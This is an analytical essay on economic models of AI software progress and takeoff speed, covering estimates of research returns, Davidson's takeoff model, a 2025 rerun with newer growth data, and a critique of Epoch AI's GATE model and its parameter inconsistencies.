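The quickest way to estimate r from the long-run result is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and say that Davidson's 2023 takeoff model relied on it. If λ is 1, Jones's figures imply an r of about 5 for Moore's law and 1/3 for the US economy as a whole. These values differ so much that a forecaster can't simply use another technology's r for software.

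Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, between 2013 and 2024. They converted its improvements in playing strength into computing time saved, which gave 255 measurements of efficiency. For research input, they used the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the network of computers that contributors use to try out changes to the engine.

They then fitted a version of the growth equation with random fluctuations. It allowed for sudden jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it began using a neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit was λ = 0.39 and φ = 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. This gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value of 1.

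The naive method would have given 2.4, nearly three times as much. It fails here because Stockfish was not on its long-run path. The fitted equation implies that a gap between the actual doubling time of S and its long-run value takes about eight years to halve, and the data cover only eleven years.

The chess estimate has two weaknesses. Contributors may run more tests when the engine seems easy to improve, in which case progress would drive research input as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but found none. The number of tests also reflects experiment compute more closely than labour, which makes the estimate hard to use for predicting what a large AI workforce would do.

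For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a long period. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of publications. For each kind of software, they started from deliberately vague assumptions that gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, then updated them using the average rate.

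| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

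All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers has no values below 1. The SAT solver estimate is also the least well supported, because its two-year doubling time comes from combining a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for Moore's law.

The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the equation and the input measure were correct. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow count of researchers in a new field can grow far faster than a broad one, so using the narrow count would lower the estimate of r. If experiment compute grew along with the number of authors, some of the progress credited to researchers came from the added compute, and the historical r would overstate what extra labour could achieve on its own.

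A more basic doubt is whether research input drives progress in the way the equation requires. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, they could not reject λ = 0, under which research input has no effect. For chess they could reject it (p = 0.004), but the equation predicted later improvements only slightly better than a version without research input. It is hard to believe that research has no effect on productivity, but the case for this particular equation relies more on its plausibility than on its fit to data.

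### Why λ and φ are hard to separate

Suppose research input and software efficiency have both doubled every year for a decade. An analyst can conclude that r is 1, but λ and φ could both be 0.4 or both be 1. In either case, the gain from doubling research input exactly offsets the extra difficulty from doubling S, so growth stays constant. Growth would differ between the two cases only if research input suddenly changed, which didn't happen during this decade.

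Real data are rarely that smooth, but they can come close. In Bloom and colleagues' US series, the correlation between productivity and research input is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, with a correlation this high, 67 years of data are about as informative for separating the exponents as three independent observations. They could separate the exponents for Stockfish because the amount of testing tracked its efficiency less closely. In computer vision, where they had one average rate, the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.05 for φ. Both intervals are much wider than the one for r.

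A forecast in which human research continues to grow smoothly requires little more than r, because only r affects the long-run rate. But automation is a sudden change of a kind missing from the historical data. The size of the initial jump depends on λ alone, and the pace afterwards depends on λ − φ, so a modeler who knows r precisely still has to guess λ.

### Estimates for AI research in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues applied the naive method to frontier AI in September 2026. They used a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that software efficiency grows 3x a year. They put the growth of research input at about 3x a year too, because staff at leading companies had grown by 2–3x a year and the supply of AI chips by about 3.3x. The ratio of the two growth rates, ln 3 / ln 3, gives an r of 1, which is exactly the threshold.

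That result is sensitive to the growth estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 2.5x a year for pretraining at frontier scale and 10x a year for all software progress. If research input still grows 3x a year, r would be about 0.8 with the first estimate and 2.1 with the second. The growth rate of research input is also uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. That rate may also be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

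Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the whole feedback loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that it rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. They assumed that better software has the same effect as more compute. With r at 1, progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by more than about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

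Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. It assumes that AI had no effect on productivity in February 2025 and multiplied it by four 16 points later. The fourfold figure is based on a survey of Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. At 9%, the three elasticities multiply to about 0.6, below the 1 that acceleration requires. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to doing much of the work, and they expect that the gain per point is rising.

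## 2023: Davidson's takeoff model and its software module

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model puts the growth equation into a forecast like Cotra's. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating the computation needed to train human-level AI, and added the effect of AI systems automating AI research along the way. Software efficiency, S, therefore depends on how much research people and AI systems do, rather than following a fixed halving time.

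### What the model forecasts

In Davidson's model, takeoff runs from the point where AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could readily do all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing the leak but not turning the wrench. The model weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work to use the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

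The forecast is about what AI could do, so slow adoption does not lengthen takeoff by this measure. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Davidson did the work, published a summary that gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in 10% of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. After adjusting by eye for what the model leaves out, Davidson gives a median of 3 years, with a wider spread.

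### The gap of four orders of magnitude

The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* collects several kinds of evidence:

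- **Progress between language models.** GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2's. Davidson's rough sense is that two more jumps of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them, which suggests about 5 OOM.
- **Differences between tasks.** Extrapolating the GPT models' scores, some language benchmarks reach 90% about 4 OOM before others. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-1, although the two have a similar number of parameters.
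- **Brain size.** Among humans, a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Extrapolated to a brain ten times the size, that is about 110 points, which would seem to be enough to cross the gap. Depending on how training compute rises with brain size, this suggests 1 or 2 OOM.
- **The difficulty of automating part of a job.** The tasks in a job are tangled together, so AI may be of little use until it can do nearly all of them. That would make the gap smaller.

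The gap also can't be larger than the distance from today's largest training run to the requirement for full automation.

The brain-size evidence seems the weakest, because it treats ability as a single scale. As Davidson points out, a person with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers, but calculators can. AI that is good at some tasks and hopeless at others could reach 20% long before it reaches 100%. The larger estimates are weakly supported too, since one of them comes from an impression of how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2.

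### How the software module works

At each time step, the model turns research into software efficiency as follows:

1. **Human labour.** People do the tasks that AI can't yet do, and divide their time evenly among them. Human research input grows by about 20% a year at first and 25% a year after "wake-up", when investors and governments grasp what advanced AI could be worth. Davidson places wake-up at the point where AI could automate about 6% of tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes it as a discontinuity in the model.
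2. **AI labour.** AI takes over a task once the largest training run is big enough to produce a system that can do it, and there is enough computation to replace the people doing it. Training is nearly always the obstacle. After wake-up, the share of the world's computation that runs AI software researchers rises quickly to between 10% and 20%.
3. **Combining the tasks.** In a simplified version, research input is I = L^(1−f) × C^f, where f is the fraction of tasks that AI does, L is human labour and C is the effective compute running AI researchers. The full model uses a constant-elasticity function across tasks, so the tasks left to people hold back the total.
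4. **Experiment compute.** A fixed share of research tasks consists of running experiments on physical compute. Neither people nor AI can substitute for it, and better software doesn't increase the supply.
5. **The penalty for parallel work.** The model raises research input to the power λ, so ten researchers working for ten years achieve more than a hundred working for one.
6. **Conversion into efficiency.** Each doubling of cumulative research input, after the penalty, produces a fixed number of doublings of S. This is the growth equation in another form.
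7. **The cap.** Returns fall towards zero as S approaches its highest possible value.
8. **Back to automation.** A higher S increases the effective compute of the largest training run, so AI can do more tasks. It also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Both effects raise research input in the next time step.

Hardware research has a similar loop, but with delays, because someone has to manufacture the new chips.

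### The values and the evidence for them

Davidson started with software efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, or growing about 1.3x a year. Most measurements he knew of gave doubling times of one to two years. He followed Cotra in assuming that progress towards human-level AI would be about half as fast as progress on ImageNet, and called this conservative.

The starting rate is the assumed growth of research input multiplied by the assumed returns to it. Davidson based the growth of input on estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, who had counted the researchers publishing machine learning papers and adjusted for salaries. After correcting for inflation, Davidson got growth of 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs between 2012 and 2020. He used the lowest figure, partly because the others seemed implausibly high. For the period after wake-up, he would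 be surprised by growth below 15% or above 40%.

To estimate r, the returns to research, Davidson divided the 52% annual growth in ImageNet efficiency by the 20% annual growth in computer vision research. (These are continuous rates, so 52% means that efficiency grew 1.7x a year.) The result was about 2.5, which he halved to 1.25 for the same reason that Cotra had lengthened her halving times. His simulations sample r from 0.8 to 5.

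The halving has a large effect because r determines the strength of the feedback as well as today's rate of progress. At 2.5, r would be far above the threshold of 1, above which AI-driven software progress accelerates on fixed hardware. At 1.25, it is close enough to the threshold that falling returns could soon push it below. Davidson puts the chance of a temporary acceleration of this kind at about 65%. Cotra's reasons for expecting slower progress on a transformative model may justify lowering the starting rate, but they don't obviously justify weakening the feedback by the same factor.

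Davidson's best guess for substitution between tasks is ρ = −0.5, an elasticity of about 0.67, which he bases on what he calls weakly relevant evidence. If AI automates a fraction x of tasks, research input rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. The factor is at most 1/(1 − x)³, even with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks.

| Share of research tasks automated | Smallest rise in research input | Largest rise in research input |
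|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |
| 90% | 10x | 1,000x |

These figures leave out experiments that need physical compute. Compute for experiments limits software research just as laboratories and equipment limit hardware research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would make hardware research progress about 100 times as fast. One footnote in the full report describes simulations without the compute limit on software research, presumably from an earlier version of the model.

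Davidson's cap on software efficiency is much higher than Cotra's caps, which ranged from a 100-fold to a 100,000-fold gain. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 without changing the cap, software efficiency rose by 6 to 7 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, so the cap must allow at least a millionfold gain.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose the largest training run has just reached 10³² effective FLOP and AI can do 20% of research tasks. The example follows the loop for a year and assumes that tasks are spread evenly, so each further tenfold increase in effective compute raises the automated share by 20 percentage points.

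- **Research input.** With 20% of tasks automated, AI raises research input by between 1.25x and 1.95x. Take a value in the middle, 1.56x.
- **Speed of research.** With λ at 0.7, a value chosen for illustration, progress is 1.37 times as fast. Davidson's own guess for this stage is about 1.3.
- **Software efficiency.** Without AI's help, S would grow by 31% a year after wake-up, or 1.36x. With it, S grows by about 1.5x, allowing for the extra difficulty that faster progress brings.
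- **Effective compute.** Davidson's growth rates for spending and chip quality after wake-up imply that physical compute in the largest run grows by about 3.2x. Effective compute therefore grows by 4.8x, or 0.68 OOM.
- **Automation.** AI can now do about 34% of research tasks. Without its help with software research, the figure would have been 33%.

A gain of one percentage point is small, but automating 34% of tasks raises research input by about 2.3x (again using the middle of the range), so software is improving at about 1.7x a year when the second year begins. At 80% automation, the same rule gives a 25-fold rise in research input and, before allowing for difficulty, makes progress about 9.5 times as fast.

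Davidson's simulations show the same late acceleration. The median doubling time of software efficiency falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two left, and 0.2 years (about ten weeks) with one left. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, growth in AI labour adds more research input than growth in human labour once AI can do about 25% of tasks, or somewhat more when bottlenecks are included.

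Once AI can do everything, software improves extremely fast. Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time of full automation, a doubling might take 100 times as many, or 4 million. If training the first fully capable AI took 10³² effective FLOP over four months, a tenth of the computing power used for training could then run about 100 million AI researchers. Davidson estimates that the first doubling would take about a month, though these figures imply about two weeks. With λ at 0.7 instead of 1, it would take about seven weeks. These estimates don't account for a shortage of compute for experiments.

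### What the results are sensitive to

Davidson first estimated how long takeoff would last if AI did nothing to speed it up. In that case, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year until the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips, and by 0.4 OOM a year after that. At those rates, effective compute takes about eight years to grow by 4 OOM. Software contributes about 1.1 of the 4 OOM, and more and better chips provide the rest. If software improved 3x a year, the same calculation would give about four years.

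The full simulation adds delays in hardware research and other frictions, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years without AI automation. Automation shortens this to about 5 years. In the 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the median falls to about 3 years, because the typical gap is only 3.3 orders of magnitude and because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

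| Change | Date of full automation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Double r from 1.25 to 2.5 | About 3 years earlier | Shorter |
| Assume faster software progress than a 2.5-year doubling | 2 to 5 years earlier | Shorter |
| Lower the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP | 2043 to 2034 | 2.9 to 1.7 years |
| Let AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer | About 5 years earlier | – |
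| Remove the speedup from AI automation | About 6 years later | 5 to 12 years |

Davidson also varied each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the FLOP gap, the penalty for parallel work and the returns to software research. The next most important parameters were how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how strongly unautomated tasks hold research back, and how far longer thinking can replace training. A reviewer who answered the *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* called the FLOP gap the most important parameter.

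Davidson's list doesn't include the cap on software improvement. That makes sense for a measure that ends at full automation, because software improves by only a few orders of magnitude before then. The cap would matter far more for how capable AI becomes afterwards.

It is more surprising that λ ranks above r. λ probably ranks higher because the initial jump in speed when AI labour arrives depends on λ and not on r.

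If the training requirement for full automation is held fixed, a wider FLOP gap makes takeoff slower but full automation earlier, because AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs less effective compute, arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. Raising the training requirement delays full automation, and Davidson generally pairs a higher requirement with a wider gap. In his best-guess runs, a requirement of 10³³ FLOP with a 3 OOM gap gives full automation in 2038, while 10³⁹ FLOP with a 6 OOM gap gives 2050. The 6 OOM increase in the requirement, partly offset by the wider gap, thus moves the date by 12 years, while changing the software assumptions moves it by 2 to 5 years.

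### The dependence on how tasks are distributed

A gap of 4 orders of magnitude sets the start and end of takeoff, but not how many tasks AI can do at each point in between. Davidson fills in those intermediate values with a method he describes as "pretty hacky". He also calls the spread of tasks across the gap a hugely important and uncertain input, since it determines how suddenly AI takes over research.

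The effect is easiest to see in a toy version of the model that Davidson uses to explain his results, where the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that AI can't do. Progress is twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks and ten times as fast when it can do 90%. If tasks are spread evenly across the gap, AI shortens takeoff by a factor of 2.5, the same as in his simulations. The other two rows below extend the toy model to uneven spreads, starting from the 12 years that takeoff would last without AI help.

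| Share of tasks automated halfway across the gap | Speedup from AI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (most tasks are hard) | 1.9x | 6.4 years |
| 60% (tasks spread evenly) | 2.5x | 4.8 years |
| 80% (a few tasks are much harder than the rest) | 3.75x | 3.2 years |

So takeoff can take twice as long even if the gap, the software parameters and the training requirement stay the same. Measuring the gap more precisely wouldn't remove this uncertainty. A forecaster would also need to know how many tasks AI can do at several points along the way.

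A more basic objection is that AI may not acquire tasks one by one in a fixed order. Davidson considered a model in which ability is a single quantity and AI improves at everything together. This model gave a takeoff of only 0.5 to 2 years, but he gives it less weight because AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others. He also concedes that the set of tasks in the economy changes over time, and that whether AI can do a task may depend on which neighbouring tasks it already does.

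Davidson responds to worries about the task percentages by saying that the results aren't sensitive to small changes in the curve. Crox's work gives this some support. He preferred a smoother curve than Davidson's, which has AI pass through the early levels of automation quickly, and found that switching made little difference to the date. Davidson also says that a sceptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale from today's AI to AI that can do everything, and that he knows of no better scale.

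The second reply doesn't quite work. An arbitrary scale would be fine for marking the start and end of takeoff, but the model also uses the percentage to calculate how much research speeds up. Relabelling 50% as 80% would raise the maximum increase in research input from 8x to 125x.

### The 2025 rerun

Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with figures from Epoch AI, which had data from 2020 to 2025, and got a date of 2030. The post compares the yearly growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had expected with Epoch AI's:

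| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Physical compute in the largest run | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is the ratio of the other two figures in its column. Davidson was badly wrong about algorithms but nearly right about compute. Software accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

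But the new growth rates don't explain the whole move to 2030, because Crox also lowered the training requirement. His separate runs show what each change did:

| Version of the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With the lower training requirement | 2032 |
| With both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is the mean that Crox gives for his scenarios. They range from 2026 to 2035, with a central case of 2027 or 2028.

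The starting date also varies between accounts. The often-quoted 2043 is the median of Davidson's 10,000 simulations, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model. A single run with Davidson's best guesses gives 2044. Crox's 2040 comes from the interactive version, which probably gives an earlier date because it lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. Davidson says this makes the best-guess date about five years earlier.

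Crox reports no run in which only the software rate changes, but the growth rates allow a rough estimate. Using Epoch AI's figures brought the date forward by a little over five years. Software accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in growth on Astral Codex Ten's numbers, and a little over half on Crox's own totals, which have effective compute growth rising from 2.5x to 12x a year. Faster software progress was therefore responsible for roughly three or four years, or between a quarter and a third of the whole shift from 2040 to late 2028. This fits Davidson's estimate that a more aggressive software assumption would bring the date forward by two to five years.

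The lower training requirement had a larger effect, but the evidence for it is weaker. Crox judged that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, citing METR's tests of AI on research engineering and interviews with researchers. He estimated that those systems were trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Extending from that point along Davidson's curve gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly 4 orders of magnitude below Davidson's. Crox acknowledges that the 2.5% is a judgment, and the result also depends on the assumed spread in training requirements across tasks. In his conservative scenario, he assumed 1% and a wider spread, which raised the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP.

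Using current systems as the starting point has the advantage that an error about past software progress matters only if it carries over into the forecast of future progress. If past progress was faster than Crox thinks, today's systems have more effective compute than he estimates, but the requirement rises by the same factor, so the gap between them stays the same.

Crox also had to choose how to make software grow at 3x a year, since the model has no separate setting for it. He left r at 1.25 and raised the growth of research input to 2.4x a year. If he had kept Davidson's 20% growth in research input, he would have needed an r of about 5.5, which is above the top of Davidson's range and would have made the feedback far stronger. Crox's choice seems more sensible, because AI companies' research computing and staff really were growing much faster than 20% a year. But at 2.4x a year, research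 input grows nearly 200-fold in six years, and software progress slows when that growth slows. For his scenarios, Crox entered growth rates by hand instead of using the model's simulation, with software progress slowing in the central case.

Astral Codex Ten also applies the lesson to Cotra, suggesting that correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations. The rerun doesn't show that, because Davidson's cap on software is much higher than Cotra's and AI in his model speeds up its own development. With software improving 3x a year, the date for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor would still be late 2043. Without her cap, it would be about 2035, and software would by then have improved about 100,000-fold, 100 times as much as she allowed for that anchor.

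## March 2025: GATE and software research as an investment

In Epoch AI's *GATE*, software progress depends on how much money the world spends on software research. Unlike Davidson's model, *GATE* doesn't calculate which research tasks AI can do, or how much that helps while people still do the rest.

GATE uses a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker that economists use to find the best path for an economy. The planner divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research, and divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can automate, and the compute left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" do them. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest. The planner chooses the whole path in advance to maximize the value of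 a representative household's consumption over time.

### Money as the research input

*GATE* uses the standard growth equation, with an extra factor that slows growth as software efficiency, S, approaches the cap:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × (log cap − log S) / log cap

Here I is annual research spending in inflation-adjusted dollars, so the model doesn't have to track human and AI labour separately. Epoch AI also argues that spending becomes a more relevant measure than labour as AI takes over research.

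The drawback is that AI feeds back into research only indirectly. In Davidson's model, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In *GATE*, better AI first has to raise world output, and the planner then has to spend some of the increase on research. Only Davidson's model splits software and hardware research into many tasks, although *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes both models that way. The tasks that AI automates in *GATE* belong to the general economy, and neither research equation includes them.

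Unlike simpler models, *GATE* accounts for the fact that software gains reach every installed chip but hardware gains reach only new ones. Suppose the world spends just enough each year to replace the 30% of its computing stock that *GATE* assumes is lost to failures and obsolescence. If S doubles, effective compute doubles at once. If hardware efficiency doubles instead, effective compute is up by 30% after one year, 51% after two and 66% after three. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought this asymmetry was critical for modeling investment and knew of no earlier work that had included it.

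### The default values

| Parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting growth of S | 70% a year | Doubling every 8 months to every 2 years | Measured rates for image and language models |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | Chess-engine estimate, adjusted for prices |
| φ | 0.32 | 0.1 to 1 | Returns of 1.25 to research labour |
| Cap on S | 10⁴ | 50 to 10⁸ | Three rough arguments |
| Starting research spending | $5 billion a year | $1 billion to $25 billion | Number of researchers × pay |

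The starting growth rate of 70% a year, or 1.7x, corresponds to a doubling time of about 16 months. The studies that Epoch AI cites found doubling times of 16 and 9 months for image classification and 8 months for language models. Like Cotra and Davidson, Epoch AI allowed for slower progress on AI in general than on narrow benchmarks. It used the slowest measured rate, while they went lower, to between 1.2x and 1.4x a year.

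**Parallel-effort exponent.** The value of λ is a product:

λ = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

Erdil and colleagues estimated the 0.4 from the Stockfish chess engine. The 0.35 converts money into labour. At that value, doubling the research budget buys only about 27% more labour, presumably because much of the extra money goes on higher pay for scarce researchers. With both factors, doubling the budget makes software progress about 10% faster, and multiplying it by 100 makes progress 1.9 times as fast.

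Neither factor is well supported. Epoch AI gives no source for the 0.35. It treats the 0.4 as a value for human labour, although the Stockfish study measured research input by the number of computer tests that contributors ran.

**Difficulty exponent.** Epoch AI took 1.25 as a typical value for r, the returns to software research, and calculated φ as 0.4/1.25 = 0.32.

Epoch AI put research spending in 2025 at $5 billion, assuming 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each. A 2019 count had found about 20,000 people publishing machine learning papers. The estimate leaves out the cost of computation for experiments, but this hardly matters because λ is so low. If true spending was $25 billion, any given later budget would produce progress about 20% slower than the default implies.

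The technical paper contains several inconsistencies:

- The table of software parameters gives a cap of 10⁴, while the text explaining it gives 10⁵.
- The table gives starting spending of $5 billion, while the text has $10 billion as its heading and then calculates $5 billion.
- The table gives λ a default of 0.0625 and a range starting at 0.14, apparently with the two numbers swapped.

The paper's value for the constant θ, 0.0307, settles the second and third, because it follows from spending of $5 billion and a λ of 0.14 but not from the alternatives.

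The online documentation, as it stood in November 2026, gives the same cap of 10⁴, spending of $5 billion and λ of 0.14. But it gives λ/φ as 1.25, which would make φ about 0.11 instead of 0.32. This is probably a mix-up between labour and money. A return of 1.25 is right for labour, where λ is 0.4, but the documentation pairs it with the λ for money. It lists λ and the ratio as inputs, but not φ, so the online simulator may well use the lower value of φ.

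### Returns to spending

With the paper's values, the return to research spending is:

r = 0.14/0.32 = 0.44

In the long run, software growth equals r times the growth in spending. Spending growth of 20% a year sustains software growth of only about 9% a year (both as continuous rates). Sustaining the starting rate of 1.7x a year would require spending to grow about 3.4x a year. Spending that started at $5 billion would then reach $2 trillion after five years and $80 trillion after eight. For comparison, *GATE* puts world output today at $110 trillion.

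So the 70% applies only to the start of the simulation. Once software has improved tenfold, maintaining the original pace of progress costs nearly $1 trillion a year. After a hundredfold improvement, it costs about $190 trillion a year. These figures leave out the cap, which makes further progress even harder.

If φ is 0.11, the returns are nearly three times as high. The same 20% growth in spending then sustains software growth of 25% a year, and sustaining software growth of 1.7x a year requires spending to grow only about 1.5x a year. The paper's other inconsistencies make much less difference.

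The paper's own framework also supports a case for higher returns. The 0.35 makes sense while research budgets mostly pay people, whose numbers are hard to increase. If AI does the research, the money buys computation instead, and supply should respond more strongly to spending. *GATE* keeps the exponent at 0.14 even after AI has automated every task. It also counts only the dollars spent, so a research budget achieves no more when better software lets each dollar run more AI researchers. If research labour grew in proportion to spending, λ would be 0.4 and r would be 1.25, with φ still at 0.32.

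These choices largely rule out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly without much more hardware or economic growth. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on *GATE*, explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. Improving software a hundredfold in the first year would require progress almost nine times as fast as at the start. With the default λ, that would take about 5 million times the starting budget, or more than 200 times world output, even without rising difficulty or a cap. *GATE* therefore provides no independent evidence against such an explosion, because its assumption that research depends on spending already excludes one.

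### How high is the cap?

Epoch AI calls the cap highly speculative and offers three ways to estimate it.

1. **The least computation needed to classify images.** A mathematical result says that fitting data smoothly takes at least as many parameters as the number of data points times the number of dimensions in the data. With 1,000 ImageNet classes and about 40 dimensions, that is 40,000 parameters. Epoch AI assumes that each image could be reduced to 400 pieces, so one image per class gives 400,000 pieces of training data. Multiplying the two numbers by 6, a standard rule for training compute, gives about 10¹¹ FLOP. One of the best image classifiers took 4 × 10²¹, which suggests room for about 10 OOM of improvement.
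2. **The human brain.** A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Davidson's median requirement for training human-level AI was 10³⁶ FLOP, so matching the brain would mean an improvement of 12 OOM.
3. **Past progress.** Software has improved by about 0.4 OOM a year since 2014, or about 4 OOM in total. Epoch AI thinks another 4 OOM is more likely than not.

The first argument is weaker than it looks because its calculation uses the number of classes, as though one image per class were enough, while the mathematical result depends on the number of data points. With ImageNet's standard training set of about 1.28 million images, the same formula leaves room for only a little over 4 OOM. The second argument depends on a very uncertain training requirement, and software could turn out to be more efficient than the brain.

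The default of 10⁴ matches only the third argument. It still seems low for a central estimate, since Epoch AI gives a better than even chance that software will improve by that much. The paper's range stops at 10⁸, which excludes the results of the other two arguments. The later documentation widens the range to between 100 and 10¹² but keeps the default. Cotra had also allowed a factor of 10⁴ for her long-horizon anchor.

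The cap slows growth long before software reaches it. At the default cap, growth is a quarter lower when S is 10. The table below shows the effect if research spending jumps to $5 trillion a year, 1,000 times the default, and stays there. The calculation starts from software growth of 1.7x a year at default spending.

| φ | Cap | Years until S = 100 | Years until S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | None | 7.5 | 18 |
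| 0.32 | 10⁴ | 11 | 42 |
| 0.11 | None | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.11 | 10⁴ | 6.2 | 15 |

The cap roughly doubles the time to a thousandfold improvement. But with the paper's φ, progress is slow even without a cap, so raising the cap would change the forecast less than the uncertainty about its level might suggest.

### How much software can contribute

*GATE* takes its training requirement from Cotra's report. Epoch AI sets the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP and puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10²⁵, a gap of 10.8 OOM. By default, the model caps software's contribution at 4 OOM.

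Another 2.5 OOM can come from letting AI systems compute for longer when they work on a task. *GATE* allows up to 5 OOM of this extra computation, and every 2 OOM substitutes for 1 OOM of training. The other 4.3 OOM must come from more physical compute for training. About 2.3 of those are available immediately, because the world's starting stock of AI chips can perform about 200 times as much computation in a year as the largest training run used, and the planner could, in principle, devote all of it to training. Better and more numerous chips must supply the last 2 OOM.

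| Cap on S | OOM still needed from physical compute |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 |
| 10⁴ | 4.3 |
| 10⁵ | 3.3 |
| 10⁸ | 0.3 |

These are minimums, because software growth falls to zero at the cap, so software never reaches it. If S is only 1,000 when AI can do everything, physical compute has to provide 5.3 orders of magnitude.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Epoch AI hasn't published a systematic sensitivity analysis, which its documentation still describes as planned. Based on experience with the model, it considers the four most important parameters to be the training requirement, the range of compute over which automation happens, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research, but not the cap.

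According to the post that introduced *GATE*, even modest returns to hardware and software research give the world enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The default returns to software spending are low, but the planner can make up for slow software progress by buying chips. In the simulations, investment in computing can exceed 10% of world output, roughly 50 times the level when the model came out. The finding therefore depends on the planner's willingness to invest and on the assumption that enough compute will eventually automate every task.

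That willingness is hard to reconcile with the real economy. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's ideal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, and that the model's default growth forecast for 2027 was 23%, which they consider extremely unlikely to prove right. They tried three optional additions that make the model more cautious:

- Companies invest less in research because competitors share the benefits.
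- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI automates can't move to other tasks.

With all three additions included, the model's economy still grew 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, and more than 30% a year around full automation. The first addition barely changed initial investment. Adding the second cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

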